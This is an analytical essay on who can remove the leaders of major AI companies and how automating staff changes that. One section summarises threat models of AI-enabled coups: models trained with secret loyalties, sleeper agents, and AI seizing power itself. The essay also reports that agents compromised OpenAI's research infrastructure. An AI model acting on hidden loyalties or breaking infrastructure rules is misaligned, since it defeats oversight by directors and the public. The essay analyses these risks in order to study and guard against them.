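OpenAI has one controlling body, while Anthropic has two. In the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and Microsoft has no vote on who sits on the board despite its larger stake.

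The foundation's directors choose their own successors. At the end of 2025, the eight directors were Altman, Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. D'Angelo was the only one of them who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

Four of the company's seven directors could dismiss Altman. If the company's board refused, the foundation could in theory replace its directors, which would take five of the foundation's eight votes. But Kolter was the only foundation director not on the company's board, so at least four of those five votes would come from company directors, who could already dismiss Altman themselves. With those two boards, the foundation's power to overrule the company did not reduce the number of directors needed to remove him.

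The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a condition that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the foundation's directors must be people who did not sit on the company's board. If one more outsider joined the foundation's board, it would have nine directors, and five votes would still be a majority. Only three of those votes would have to come from the company's seven directors, too few to dismiss anyone on the company's own board. The foundation could then remove a chief executive whom most of the company's directors wanted to keep.

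The other terms limit what the company can do without giving the attorneys general a vote on its leader:

- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. Its chair, who was Kolter at the time of the restructuring, can't be a director of the company, but may observe its board meetings.
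- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

If OpenAI broke these terms, the attorneys general could go to court. They can't dismiss Altman for a decision they merely dislike, but they might qualify as essential non-voters in a dispute about whether he had broken the terms, since they can act alone and a settlement might include a new chief executive.

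The counts assume that the foundation acts by simple majority. If its rules required six of eight votes to remove a company director, Altman could block a removal with three votes, including his own, instead of four. Apart from D'Angelo, Altman's colleagues on the foundation's board all joined when he returned or later, so they may be reluctant to oppose him, which the counts don't reflect.

### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

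The people who can remove the leader are easier to count at SpaceX and Meta. According to regulatory filings from before the merger with xAI, Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's equity but 79% of its votes, because his shares carry extra votes. He can elect every director. Press accounts of the documents for the company's 2026 share offering also describe a rule that only holders of the high-vote shares can remove Musk from his posts. He owns nearly all of those shares, so directors who wanted him out would need his consent.

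Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its stock, since each of his Class B shares carries ten votes. Issuing new shares could dilute his control, but Meta would have to increase the number of ordinary voting shares by more than half before he lost his majority. The Anthropic founders' share can't be diluted this way, because it carries 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many shares the company sells.

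Zuckerberg can keep his majority for life without anyone's cooperation, while the Anthropic founders need at least one another's. In the selectorate model, neither Musk nor Zuckerberg has to meet a loyalty condition. Both still depend on engineers, lenders and governments, but those groups can't remove them under their companies' rules.

Alphabet differs because its controlling shareholders don't run it. Page and Brin, Google's founders, stepped back from management in 2019. Each has roughly a quarter of the votes, which gives them just over half together. If they agreed, they could replace the whole board and, through it, Pichai. If they disagreed, outside shareholders would decide, much as they would in a deadlock at Anthropic. A majority of Alphabet's directors can also vote to dismiss Pichai.

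The relevant leader of a particular AI laboratory may be someone below the parent company's chief executive. The head of Google DeepMind reports to Pichai and has no separate board to appeal to. Whoever runs SpaceX's AI division is in the same position under Musk. One person can dismiss each of these leaders, even if they are very important to the technology.

### Published rules and private agreements

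Published documents support most of the conclusions about Anthropic, including the division of the general vote, the number of directors the trust elects and the end of the Class F share when too few founders remain. They also support the conclusions about the high-vote shares at Meta and Alphabet, which report their largest voters every year.

Other conclusions depend on agreements that shareholders may never see. In early October, loops noted that the trust agreement was private and that the trust didn't have to file anything publicly. The charter also referred to a voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed. That agreement could require the trust to appoint particular kinds of directors, which would give the trustees less freedom in filling their four seats than they appear to have. The trust agreement probably includes a way to dissolve the trust, but loops could only presume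 this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), republished from the *Wall Street Journal*, also called the trust opaque.

The 33 exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October made some private terms public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these include a 12% cap on Amazon's stake and an arrangement under which Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The cap must use a different measure from the 14.6% in the prospectus. The charities' votes make little difference while the founders control 50.1%, but they would matter more if the founders were deadlocked.

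Suppliers may also have influence through their contracts, which set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent for computing equipment. Zinner cautions that having these contractual rights doesn't show that a supplier has ever used them to pressure the company. Without evidence that one has, suppliers don't belong in the coalition.

The conditions that the attorneys general set for OpenAI are public, but outsiders can't check every understanding between the company, its directors and its investors. They can't see informal promises at Anthropic either. If four founders had agreed always to vote together, the charter would not show it, and the other three would have no power over the Class F share.

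### Protection from investors or freedom from any check

In a filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Anthropic argues that its founders should have extra votes because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". An ordinary shareholder majority could replace a chief executive who delayed a profitable model for safety reasons. Public benefit status alone doesn't prevent this, because investors would still elect the directors. If the aim is to let a company accept lower profits, somebody other than investors has to control the board.

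Critics reply that people whom investors can't remove may be impossible for anyone to remove. The law professor Jesse Fried made this argument to Fortune (2026) about Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company, an independent board kept authority over its social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven US states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever that were together worth almost $1 billion. Fried says that the directors "could do whatever they wanted", regardless of the damage to Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. Fortune compares this arrangement to OpenAI's structure before the 2025 restructuring, when nonprofit directors controlled a business.

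The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is partly fair, because Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and lose no money if the shares fall. But the Ben & Jerry's board made decisions about products, whereas the trustees can only choose and remove directors, who have a legal duty to consider shareholders. Fried's objection also depends on harm to shareholders being the main danger. Someone who worries more about AI harming everyone else might accept the risk to shareholders.

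Share prices offer the critics little support. In data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites, US technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on it. The data also cover only the first three years, when a founder is less likely to have stayed too long, and don't measure whether the companies kept to a mission.

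Selectorate theory can't settle the dispute over insulating leaders from removal, because it doesn't predict how a leader will use the freedom that insulation gives. The case for insulation therefore depends on the character of particular people and on whether their successors will share it. Supporters of founder control have to trust Zuckerberg or Musk for as long as he keeps his shares, and no rule requires a review of whether he still deserves that trust.

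The founders also have financial interests. At the offer price of $83, each Anthropic founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. That is still a strong reason to care about the share price, even though they are protected from investors. The trustees have a weaker financial motive, but they probably know much less about the company. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

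At Meta and SpaceX, nobody outside the leader's own group could remove the leader without his consent. The case against insulating leaders from removal is therefore strongest at these two companies, and neither has given an independent body the right to choose its directors in exchange for that protection. Alphabet's two founders can outvote Pichai, and nobody can outvote the two of them together. Altman answers to a foundation whose board he sits on. Of the five leaders, only Dario Amodei could lose his job to directors chosen by people who neither own shares in the company nor work there.

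It is unclear whether the trustees would ever use that power. They share responsibility for the company's success with the people they are supposed to check, and the founders may be able to overrule them with employees' help. A decision to remove a director over the founders' objections would be better evidence of the trust's independence than anything in the prospectus. If the founders then asked employees to reverse it, the result would also show how much power the trust's majority gives it in practice.

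## Forecasting control of AI companies as AI replaces staff

Automation barely changes who can vote on a company's leader. If Anthropic replaced most of its engineers with AI, the trust would still elect four of the seven directors and the founders would still have 50.1% of the general vote. But the effective coalition could change a great deal, because a leader has little reason to fear a walkout by people whose work AI can do. A forecast therefore has to start with how much the companies still need their staff.

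### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic reports the highest figures. According to its *When AI builds itself*, its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code by May 2026. Anthropic's October securities filing put the share above 90% for September. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

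By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute to the work.

Much of this gap could come from what the two companies count. Suppose an engineer describes a change, an AI model writes all the code, and the engineer corrects it once. Anthropic would count the code as written by AI, while Google would count the change as needing a human. Two companies that worked the same way could therefore report 90% and 88%.

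OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, worked 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August for every day of human labor in the company's research organization. Before June, they had worked less time than the humans. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

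It is less clear how much all this speeds up research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. That is more optimistic than Google's October report. Kavukcuoglu may have had newer work in mind, or may simply judge the same work more favorably.

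*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a split between observers who think full automation of AI research is coming and others who see only an extension of existing software tools. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki have retreated from fully autonomous research by that date and now talk about a "tandem" of humans and machines. Some staff would keep their leverage under that arrangement.

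### What the companies pay for their staff

Anthropic still spends heavily on staff. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports a cost of $107,000 per worker each month. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports personnel expenses of $3.15 billion for the first half of 2026, about 19% of revenue.

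Employees also hold options and stock units worth about $232.5 billion at the offer price, or $43.9 million per worker, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). This figure doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options, and holdings probably differ greatly between early and recent recruits. The total is about nine times the nearly $25 billion that Satya Nadella thought it would cost Microsoft to match the pay and equity of OpenAI's whole staff in 2023. A rival would find it much harder to do the same for Anthropic's employees, though it would not have to replace any equity they could keep after leaving.

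These sums suggest that Anthropic does not expect to manage without its staff soon, but pay can lag behind changes in how much a company needs its staff. Anthropic promised much of this equity when AI could do less, and the awards have since risen in value with the company.

Prospectuses are less informative, because companies that sell shares in the United States routinely warn investors that losing key people could hurt the business, whether or not the danger is serious. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's version under the heading "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", but regards most of what such filings contain as boilerplate. In his reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. A change in the warning would reveal more about who could threaten the leader, for example if a company still listed its executives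 as essential but stopped listing its engineers.

### Why a share of tasks is not a share of bargaining power

In the bargaining example used earlier for OpenAI's staff, a project earns $12 million with one engineer and nothing without her, so she gets $6 million. If AI takes over 90% of her tasks but the project would fail without the other 10%, she still gets $6 million. If AI also raises the project's earnings to $40 million, she gets $20 million.

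Her bargaining power falls only when the company can earn something without her. If AI alone could earn $9 million from the original project, she would add $3 million and get half of that, $1.5 million.

An analyst therefore needs to know how much a company would lose if its staff left, and how soon. The published percentages don't measure this. Google's 88% shows that most code changes needed a human, but many may have needed only a correction that thousands of engineers could have made. A researcher who decides which model to train next might write none of the code and still be very hard to replace.

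A board can wait out a staff threat to quit if the departures would take months to harm the company. OpenAI's directors had only days to respond to such a threat in 2023. If AI agents could keep a company's products running and its research moving for six months, the board could use that time to hire replacements. A company could test this by leaving agents in charge of one important system for a month and recording each time they needed help.

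AI may also make it harder for staff to act together, even before it can replace them. In Anthropic's article, one employee says colleagues used to build ties by doing each other small favors. Asking Claude is faster, but the employee calls each such request "a lost bid for human collaboration". Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems noticed attendance falling, and one stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, and staff can evidently still organize, since more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a joint statement in July 2026.

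### The forecast in numbers

The formula from the worked example of the chief executive's survival can show what happens as the coalition shrinks. The numbers are illustrative, with δ = 0.5 and p = 100 as before. The company has resources of 1,000 to distribute, and at first 1,000 people could belong to the coalition. The leader needs 500 of them, perhaps because the company would stop working if half of its staff refused to cooperate. Automation then reduces the number needed to 50 and later to 5.

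| W | S | Leader must spend | Private goods as a share of spending | Private reward per insider | Left to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 852 | 17% | 0.3 | 148 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 375 | 67% | 5 | 625 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 264 | 95% | 50 | 736 |
| 5 | 10 | 459 | 95% | 87 | 541 |

Most of the change happens long before the company is fully automated. Cutting the number of essential people from 500 to 50 frees 477 for the leader, and cutting it from 50 to 5 frees only another 111. Spending on public goods, the only benefit that reaches people outside the coalition, falls from 710 to 125 after the first cut and to 13 after the second.

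In the last row, the pool of replacements shrinks too, as it would if only ten people understood the AI systems well enough to supervise them. Each insider then has an even chance of a place under a new leader, so the current leader has to pay much more for their loyalty and keeps less than with a coalition of 50 drawn from 1,000 people.

Automation could enlarge or shrink the pool, S. S stays large if any competent manager can supervise AI, but could become very small if supervision takes years of experience with one company's systems. A leader who understood this would try to widen the pool by training deputies, moving people between teams and insisting on clear records, all of which would also look like good management. Enlarging an already large pool would help the leader little, however. With W at 5, raising S from 1,000 to infinity reduces necessary spending only from 264 to 262.

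The amount the company has to distribute could matter more than either number. Required spending is a fixed share of R in this example, so if AI increased R tenfold, the amount the leader keeps would also grow tenfold, to about 7,360 with five supporters. Shrinking the coalition from 500 to 5 raises the amount the leader keeps only fivefold. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% on a year earlier, but much of that revenue must be spent on computing and is not available for rewards.

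The result is much weaker if insiders gain mainly through the share price. With p at 0.5, which matched the small private share of rewards in the average listed company, the same fall from 500 to 5 reduces required spending only from 999 to 841. An Anthropic engineer who already has $40 million in stock may care more about the company's value than about next year's bonus. The forecast fits best where the leader decides who gets new grants and promotions and these are large compared with what people already own.

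### Leaders who need nobody

Even with W at 5, the leader has to keep five people content. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what could happen if AI let a leader do without human supporters. They focus mostly on the seizure of a state, but they think the heads of AI companies are among the people most likely to attempt it.

One argument starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. In selectorate theory's terms, the leader would no longer have to meet a loyalty condition for the work done by AI, because the systems don't need private goods and a rival's offer can't tempt them.

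In an example from Forethought, an AI company builds a system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical requests too, but managers argue that this would reduce productivity. The system will then carry out legal but harmful orders that human engineers might have resisted or reported.

One such order could be to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty. Such models would appear to serve their users and the law while advancing one person's interests. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, a few compromised systems could pass the loyalty on, eventually to models that governments and armies use. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, so the basic idea is feasible.

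A third danger is that a chief executive could reserve the strongest models for a few people, citing security or productivity, and use the models to plan strategy or find weaknesses in other organizations' computers. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties easier to create and harder for outsiders to detect.

The authors accept that all this requires AI far beyond what existed in 2025, better than the top human experts in areas such as cyber offence and strategic planning. They also don't expect AI to be unquestioningly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make it follow the law. If developers failed to control their models, the AI might help a leader seize power and then take that power for itself.

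The argument is convincing about work but less convincing about board votes. Even a chief executive whose AI engineers obeyed perfectly could lose the job if four directors voted for dismissal. The outcome would then depend on whether the AI obeyed that particular person or whoever held the post.

Automation could make the chief executive easier to remove if the AI obeyed whoever held the post. OpenAI's directors could probably have ignored the staff's threat to leave in 2023 with AI engineers that would work for any chief executive the board appointed. The people with votes would gain power. At Anthropic these are the trust's directors, but at Meta and SpaceX they are the chief executives themselves, Zuckerberg and Musk.

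If the AI obeyed a particular person, the directors might dismiss that person and find they had lost control of the company's systems. They would need a court order and somebody able to enforce it. An analyst should find out who can change the instructions, passwords and access rules for a company's most important AI systems, and whether the directors could take that control without the chief executive's help.

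Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. If only current employees count, a smaller workforce would mean that fewer people decide whether to give that support, and management would have chosen to keep all of them. This could make the override easier to use at the same time that the trust's directors stop having to worry about a walkout.

### Concentration without a plot

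Power can also concentrate in a few people without anyone planning it. AI systems can work around the clock and usually cost much less than engineers for the same task. Human colleagues may slow the AI systems down, and a company that keeps people involved for oversight risks falling behind a rival that doesn't. Managers can stop involving staff in important decisions without firing anyone.

Staff can't warn anyone about a change they don't understand, and Anthropic's own account shows how they could start to lose that understanding. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if its engineers can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. One employee says that on days when everything breaks, they have no idea what they have been working on.

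Replacing staff who can inform the board could matter more to a leader's survival than the loss of staff bargaining power. OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they needed insiders such as Sutskever and Murati to give them reasons to do it. If AI wrote the logs and incident reports and the chief executive controlled the AI, directors would have fewer independent sources. The formal coalition would be the same size but much less likely to act against the chief executive.

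But AI could also improve oversight. A board could assign its own AI auditors to read every message and code change, which no human committee could do. Directors could end up better or worse informed, depending on who instructed the auditors and who could restrict the auditors' access.

### Predictions and the evidence so far

If automation is already reducing the number of people a leader needs, outsiders should be able to see some of the effects. The table compares what to expect in that case with what to expect if leaders still depend on their staff.

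| What to watch | If leaders need staff less | If staff still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | New rewards go mostly to a small group | Rewards remain large across the company |
| Access to the best models | The leader's allies keep access that others lose | The same limits apply to executives and researchers |
| Secrecy | Staff and outsiders learn less about major decisions | Staff keep enough access to notice problems and report them |
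| Dismissals | Leaders fire critics with rare skills at little cost | Leaders fire only critics whom they can easily replace |
| Staff protest | Leaders ignore even large protests | Large protests change costly decisions |

The pay figures give little sign that staff have lost bargaining power. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose to $6.6 million from $1.4 million in an earlier 12-month period, so a fall in staff's share of revenue would not be surprising even if their bargaining power had not changed. Average equity of $43.9 million also makes it hard to argue that only a few insiders benefit. The split of new grants between senior and junior staff would be a better test, but outsiders rarely see it.

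On 7 August 2026, OpenAI required staff to run Astra, one of its strongest models, in more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. The restriction applied to where the model could run, followed a specific safety concern, and appeared in a public report. These facts make it less suspicious, although a leader who wanted to reserve the best models for allies might announce something similar. It would look more suspicious if the chief executive's closest colleagues were exempt.

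Researchers also use AI very unevenly. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most are more hesitant. If so, the gap comes from researchers' habits rather than rationing by the leader, but it could still make the heaviest users unusually hard to replace.

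Recent evidence points against the forecast about secrecy. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published details of how much of their research AI does, and OpenAI argued that companies should be required to track this publicly. But companies choose what to disclose. The forecast is about who can give the strongest models instructions without review, and the companies have revealed much less about that than about how much work AI does.

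Dismissals are the hardest of the five to interpret. Google fired about 50 protesters in 2024 and Microsoft fired several in 2025, but such large employers could have replaced them without AI. A clearer sign would be a company dismissing a researcher with rare skills with no delay to its work. Leaders may also avoid dismissals by hiring fewer people, which attracts less attention.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories of their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", included Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

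This was a success for the organizers but a poor test of staff's power over their leaders, because some leaders had signed too. The statement also asked the government to act, so the companies could support it without changing anything themselves. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company does not intend to slow down on its own.

The other letter put staff in conflict with their employers. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees urged the two companies to resist similar pressure, while both were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Despite the letter, Google had a Pentagon contract by July, and the safety researcher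 Alex Turner resigned over it.

In 2018, about 4,000 signatures had been enough to end Google's involvement in Project Maven. The contrast fits the forecast better than anything else on the list, but automation is probably not the main reason. Google had already refused to give in to employees over Project Nimbus in 2024, when AI could do much less of its engineers' work. Military contracts had also become more valuable, and the government had shown that it would punish a company for refusing.

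### How the forecast could be wrong

The illustration assumes that staff have power to lose. If they never belonged to the coalition, automation changes much less. If a chief executive had always depended on 12 directors and senior managers, cutting that number to 5, with S at 1,000, would reduce the required spending only from 282 to 264. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could protect a leader, but nobody has shown that they could remove one. Even so, staff who were never in the coalition may have restrained leaders by asking awkward questions or talking to the board.

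The experts who remain could also become more powerful. If a company needs only ten people to direct its AI research, each of them controls far more work than a researcher does now, and ten people can agree to refuse together much more easily than 700 can. This is probably the best reason to doubt that automation will end leaders' dependence on their staff in the next few years.

But a small group also costs less to win over. In the last row of the forecast, each insider receives 87, compared with 0.3 when the leader needed 500 people. Experts who received that much would have a lot of influence but very little reason to use it for anyone else. They might demand a larger share while helping the leader ignore other employees and the public.

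Their advantage may not last, either. Anthropic selected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged the answers. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model in April 2026 did so 64%. The test favors Claude because it includes only questionable human choices, but the improvement suggests that research judgment may not remain a purely human skill.

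As companies replace labor with computing, they may come to depend more on chipmakers, cloud companies and investors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. If revenue fell short, Anthropic's suppliers and lenders could become very influential. But as long as Anthropic pays its bills, most of them would fail the test for essential non-voters. Shareholders have little power to remove the leaders of Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX.

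Governments are more plausible replacements for staff as a check on company leaders. The White House could have blocked Jensen Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, and the Pentagon's action against Anthropic showed how much pressure officials can put on an AI company. But the Pentagon used that pressure to demand military uses that many employees opposed. A government can also coerce a company run by a few people more easily than one that depends on thousands of employees who might refuse.

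Competition also limits what leaders can do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI leaders that development may need to slow, although any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors. A chief executive who wasted half the company's resources would soon fall behind too, however loyal the board was.

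In the selectorate model, competition between companies reduces R, the amount available to distribute, but it doesn't create a challenger for the chief executive's job. It also doesn't stop a leader from favoring allies or hiding information when this doesn't make the products worse. Competition pushes companies to replace staff faster, and it would no longer limit a leader much if one company used automated research to get far ahead of the others.

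Finally, AI systems might themselves refuse orders. Forethought recommends that companies train AI research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone bypass security. An AI that reliably refused such requests could meet the three conditions for being an essential non-voter.

Copies of a single model could easily refuse together, since they would tend to respond to the same order in the same way. They would have more trouble meeting the condition of being hard to replace. Within a week of OpenAI restricting Astra, other models had taken up about 85% of the computing power it lost. A leader whose model refused an order could similarly switch to another model, or retrain the one that refused.

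Third, the refusal must threaten the chief executive's hold on the job. To do that, it would have to reach directors who could act on it, through a channel the chief executive could not shut off.

Leaders can't assume that AI agents will obey them, either. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But agents that break rules for their own purposes can't replace employees with a conscience, because the directors couldn't rely on those agents any more than the chief executive could.

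## Judging safeguards against control by a few insiders

If automation leaves a chief executive depending on fewer people, a safeguard has to make the leader depend on someone new or protect the dependence that remains. Three questions help to tell which proposals would do this:

1. Does it add someone whose refusal could cost the leader the post?
2. Does it make someone the leader already depends on harder to replace?
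3. Does it only give information to people who can already act?

Information can do much to check a leader if it reaches people who can remove him. OpenAI's directors relied partly on Sutskever's memo when they dismissed Altman. The same memo would have much less effect at Meta, where Zuckerberg can replace any director who acts on it.

Some measures only restrict what a leader can do in office. They may still be worth having, but the analyst should check whether the leader can remove the restriction.

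### Directors elected by employees

Employee-elected directors can vote to dismiss the chief executive, so they pass the first test. Germany has had them for decades. Employees generally elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000. This board appoints and dismisses the executives. In the larger companies, shareholders can choose the chair if the two sides disagree, and the chair has an extra vote to break ties. Employees' directors therefore can't remove a chief executive on their own, but they can decide the vote when the shareholders' directors are split.

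The best evidence on the effects of employee directors comes from a change in German law. Until August 1994, nearly all German stock corporations, however small, had to give employees a third of their board seats. The law then exempted new companies with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep their employee directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares companies founded shortly before and after the change. Employee directors did not raise wage premiums and had no clear effect on profits. Companies with employee directors built up more capital, although economists had often feared that owners would invest less.

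This is good evidence against the claim that employee directors drain a company's money, at least when they hold a minority of seats. It doesn't show that employee directors make chief executives easier to remove. Staff at AI companies also own a lot of stock, so employee directors there might vote much as shareholders would.

The effect on removal depends on how the new directors vote. Suppose a board of seven consists of the chief executive, two allies who always vote the same way, and four independent directors. Dismissing the chief executive takes a majority of all seats. The table shows the number of routes to removal, meaning the different groups with exactly enough votes to dismiss the chief executive.

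| Board | Votes needed | Routes if neither employee director is committed to the chief executive | Routes if one is | Routes if both are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven seats, no employee directors | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine seats, two employee directors added | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Seven seats, employee directors replace the two allies | 4 | 15 | 5 | 1 |

On the original board, removing the chief executive requires all four independent directors to agree. With nine seats, six combinations of directors can do it: all four independents with either employee director, or any three independents with both. The chief executive could previously survive by winning over one independent director, and now has to win over two of the six independent and employee directors.

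But if both employee directors back the chief executive, the board cannot dismiss that person, because dismissal now takes five votes and the four independents are no longer enough on their own. Anthropic's trust would have the same problem if the company added two employee seats, because the trust's four directors would no longer be a majority.

It would be safer to give employees the seats that the chief executive's allies hold. Even if both employee directors were loyal to the chief executive, the independents would keep the route they started with. The board would also stay the same size, which matters because larger boards seem to have hurt performance in the German companies that Jenter, Schmid and Urban studied. It would be difficult to persuade whoever fills those seats to give them up. At Anthropic, the founders would have to give up two of their three seats.

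Employee directors could realistically protect the leader. If two staff-elected directors had joined OpenAI's board of six in 2023, dismissing Altman would have taken five votes instead of four, so at least one of the two would have had to agree. More than 90% of the staff signed the letter demanding his return. But employee directors could also have warned the rest of the board how the staff would react, which Sutskever said he hadn't expected.

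Automation also shrinks the electorate. Anthropic reached 5,300 employees in 2026, so a candidate would need 2,651 votes for a majority if everyone voted. If the workforce fell to 500, 251 votes would be enough. A charter could reduce this problem by fixing the number of employee seats regardless of headcount, and by letting former staff vote for a few years after they leave. Employees would also need the right to nominate candidates. FIFA's wider vote on World Cup hosts gave members little choice once a smaller council could leave only one bid on the ballot.

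Chief executives can also win over employee directors after the election. At Volkswagen, managers secretly paid bonuses of nearly €2 million to Klaus Volkert, who led the employees' works council and sat on the supervisory board. Courts convicted Volkert and the personnel director who had approved the payments. To limit the temptation, German unions expect their members on supervisory boards to give most of their fees to a foundation.

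Leaks are a more serious worry at an AI company than at most others. Employee directors would learn about unreleased models, security weaknesses and planned layoffs, and the colleagues who elected them would want to know about the layoffs. Employee directors would have the same duty of confidentiality as other directors. Withholding board papers from them would reduce the risk, but a chief executive who decided which papers to withhold could hide anything important from them.

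### Trusts, expiring votes and shared approval

A trust or foundation that chooses most of the directors can have the leader removed. It is a weaker safeguard if its members know only what the leader tells them or keep choosing successors who agree with the leader. A budget for their own staff and the right to question employees in private would help with the first problem. Term limits would help with the second, although they would also remove members just as they came to understand the company.

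Time limits on high-vote shares convert them into ordinary shares on a fixed date. A time limit would cut Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes from about 61% to less than 15%, and other shareholders could then elect directors willing to dismiss him. Musk might keep control of SpaceX even with a time limit. With the 42% of the equity that he held before the merger with xAI, he would still win any vote in which fewer than about 72% of the other shares took part.

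A leader who controls the votes can also extend the time limit before it expires, so the charter should let only the other shareholders vote on an extension. Zuckerberg and Musk control their companies' charters, so any such rule would now need their agreement. Investors therefore have the best chance of getting one before a company first sells shares to the public.

A time limit on founders' voting control shifts power to investors. It therefore makes less sense at a company that relies on founder control to turn down profitable but dangerous projects, unless a trust or another independent body takes over the votes.

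Requiring several people to approve a major training run or release doesn't affect who can dismiss the chief executive. The requirement works only if the chief executive can't replace people who refuse. If three people must approve, and each would independently refuse a harmful order half the time, the order would get through one time in eight. If the chief executive could replace anyone who refused, the order would eventually get through. The independent directors should therefore appoint the approvers, and dismissing one should require those directors' consent. This would make the approvers harder to replace, so the rule would pass the second test.

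Forethought makes a related recommendation that different teams of people control different stages of AI development, even after AI can do all the work. One team might control the training data and another the computers, so that no single manager could tamper with a model unnoticed. Forethought also recommends that several people review all the code.

These rules slow a company down, and any one approver could hold up a release to win an unrelated argument. Allowing three of five approvers to decide would reduce that risk but make it easier for a bad decision to get through. A company should need approval to start or expand something risky but not to stop it, because it may need to shut down a model within minutes.

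### What the state laws reveal and who can act on it

Three US states have passed laws requiring large AI companies to disclose information about dangerous models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does much of a similar Illinois law. Some of the Illinois duties, including the annual audit, start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

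Most of the duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send state officials a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. The table shows the main differences.

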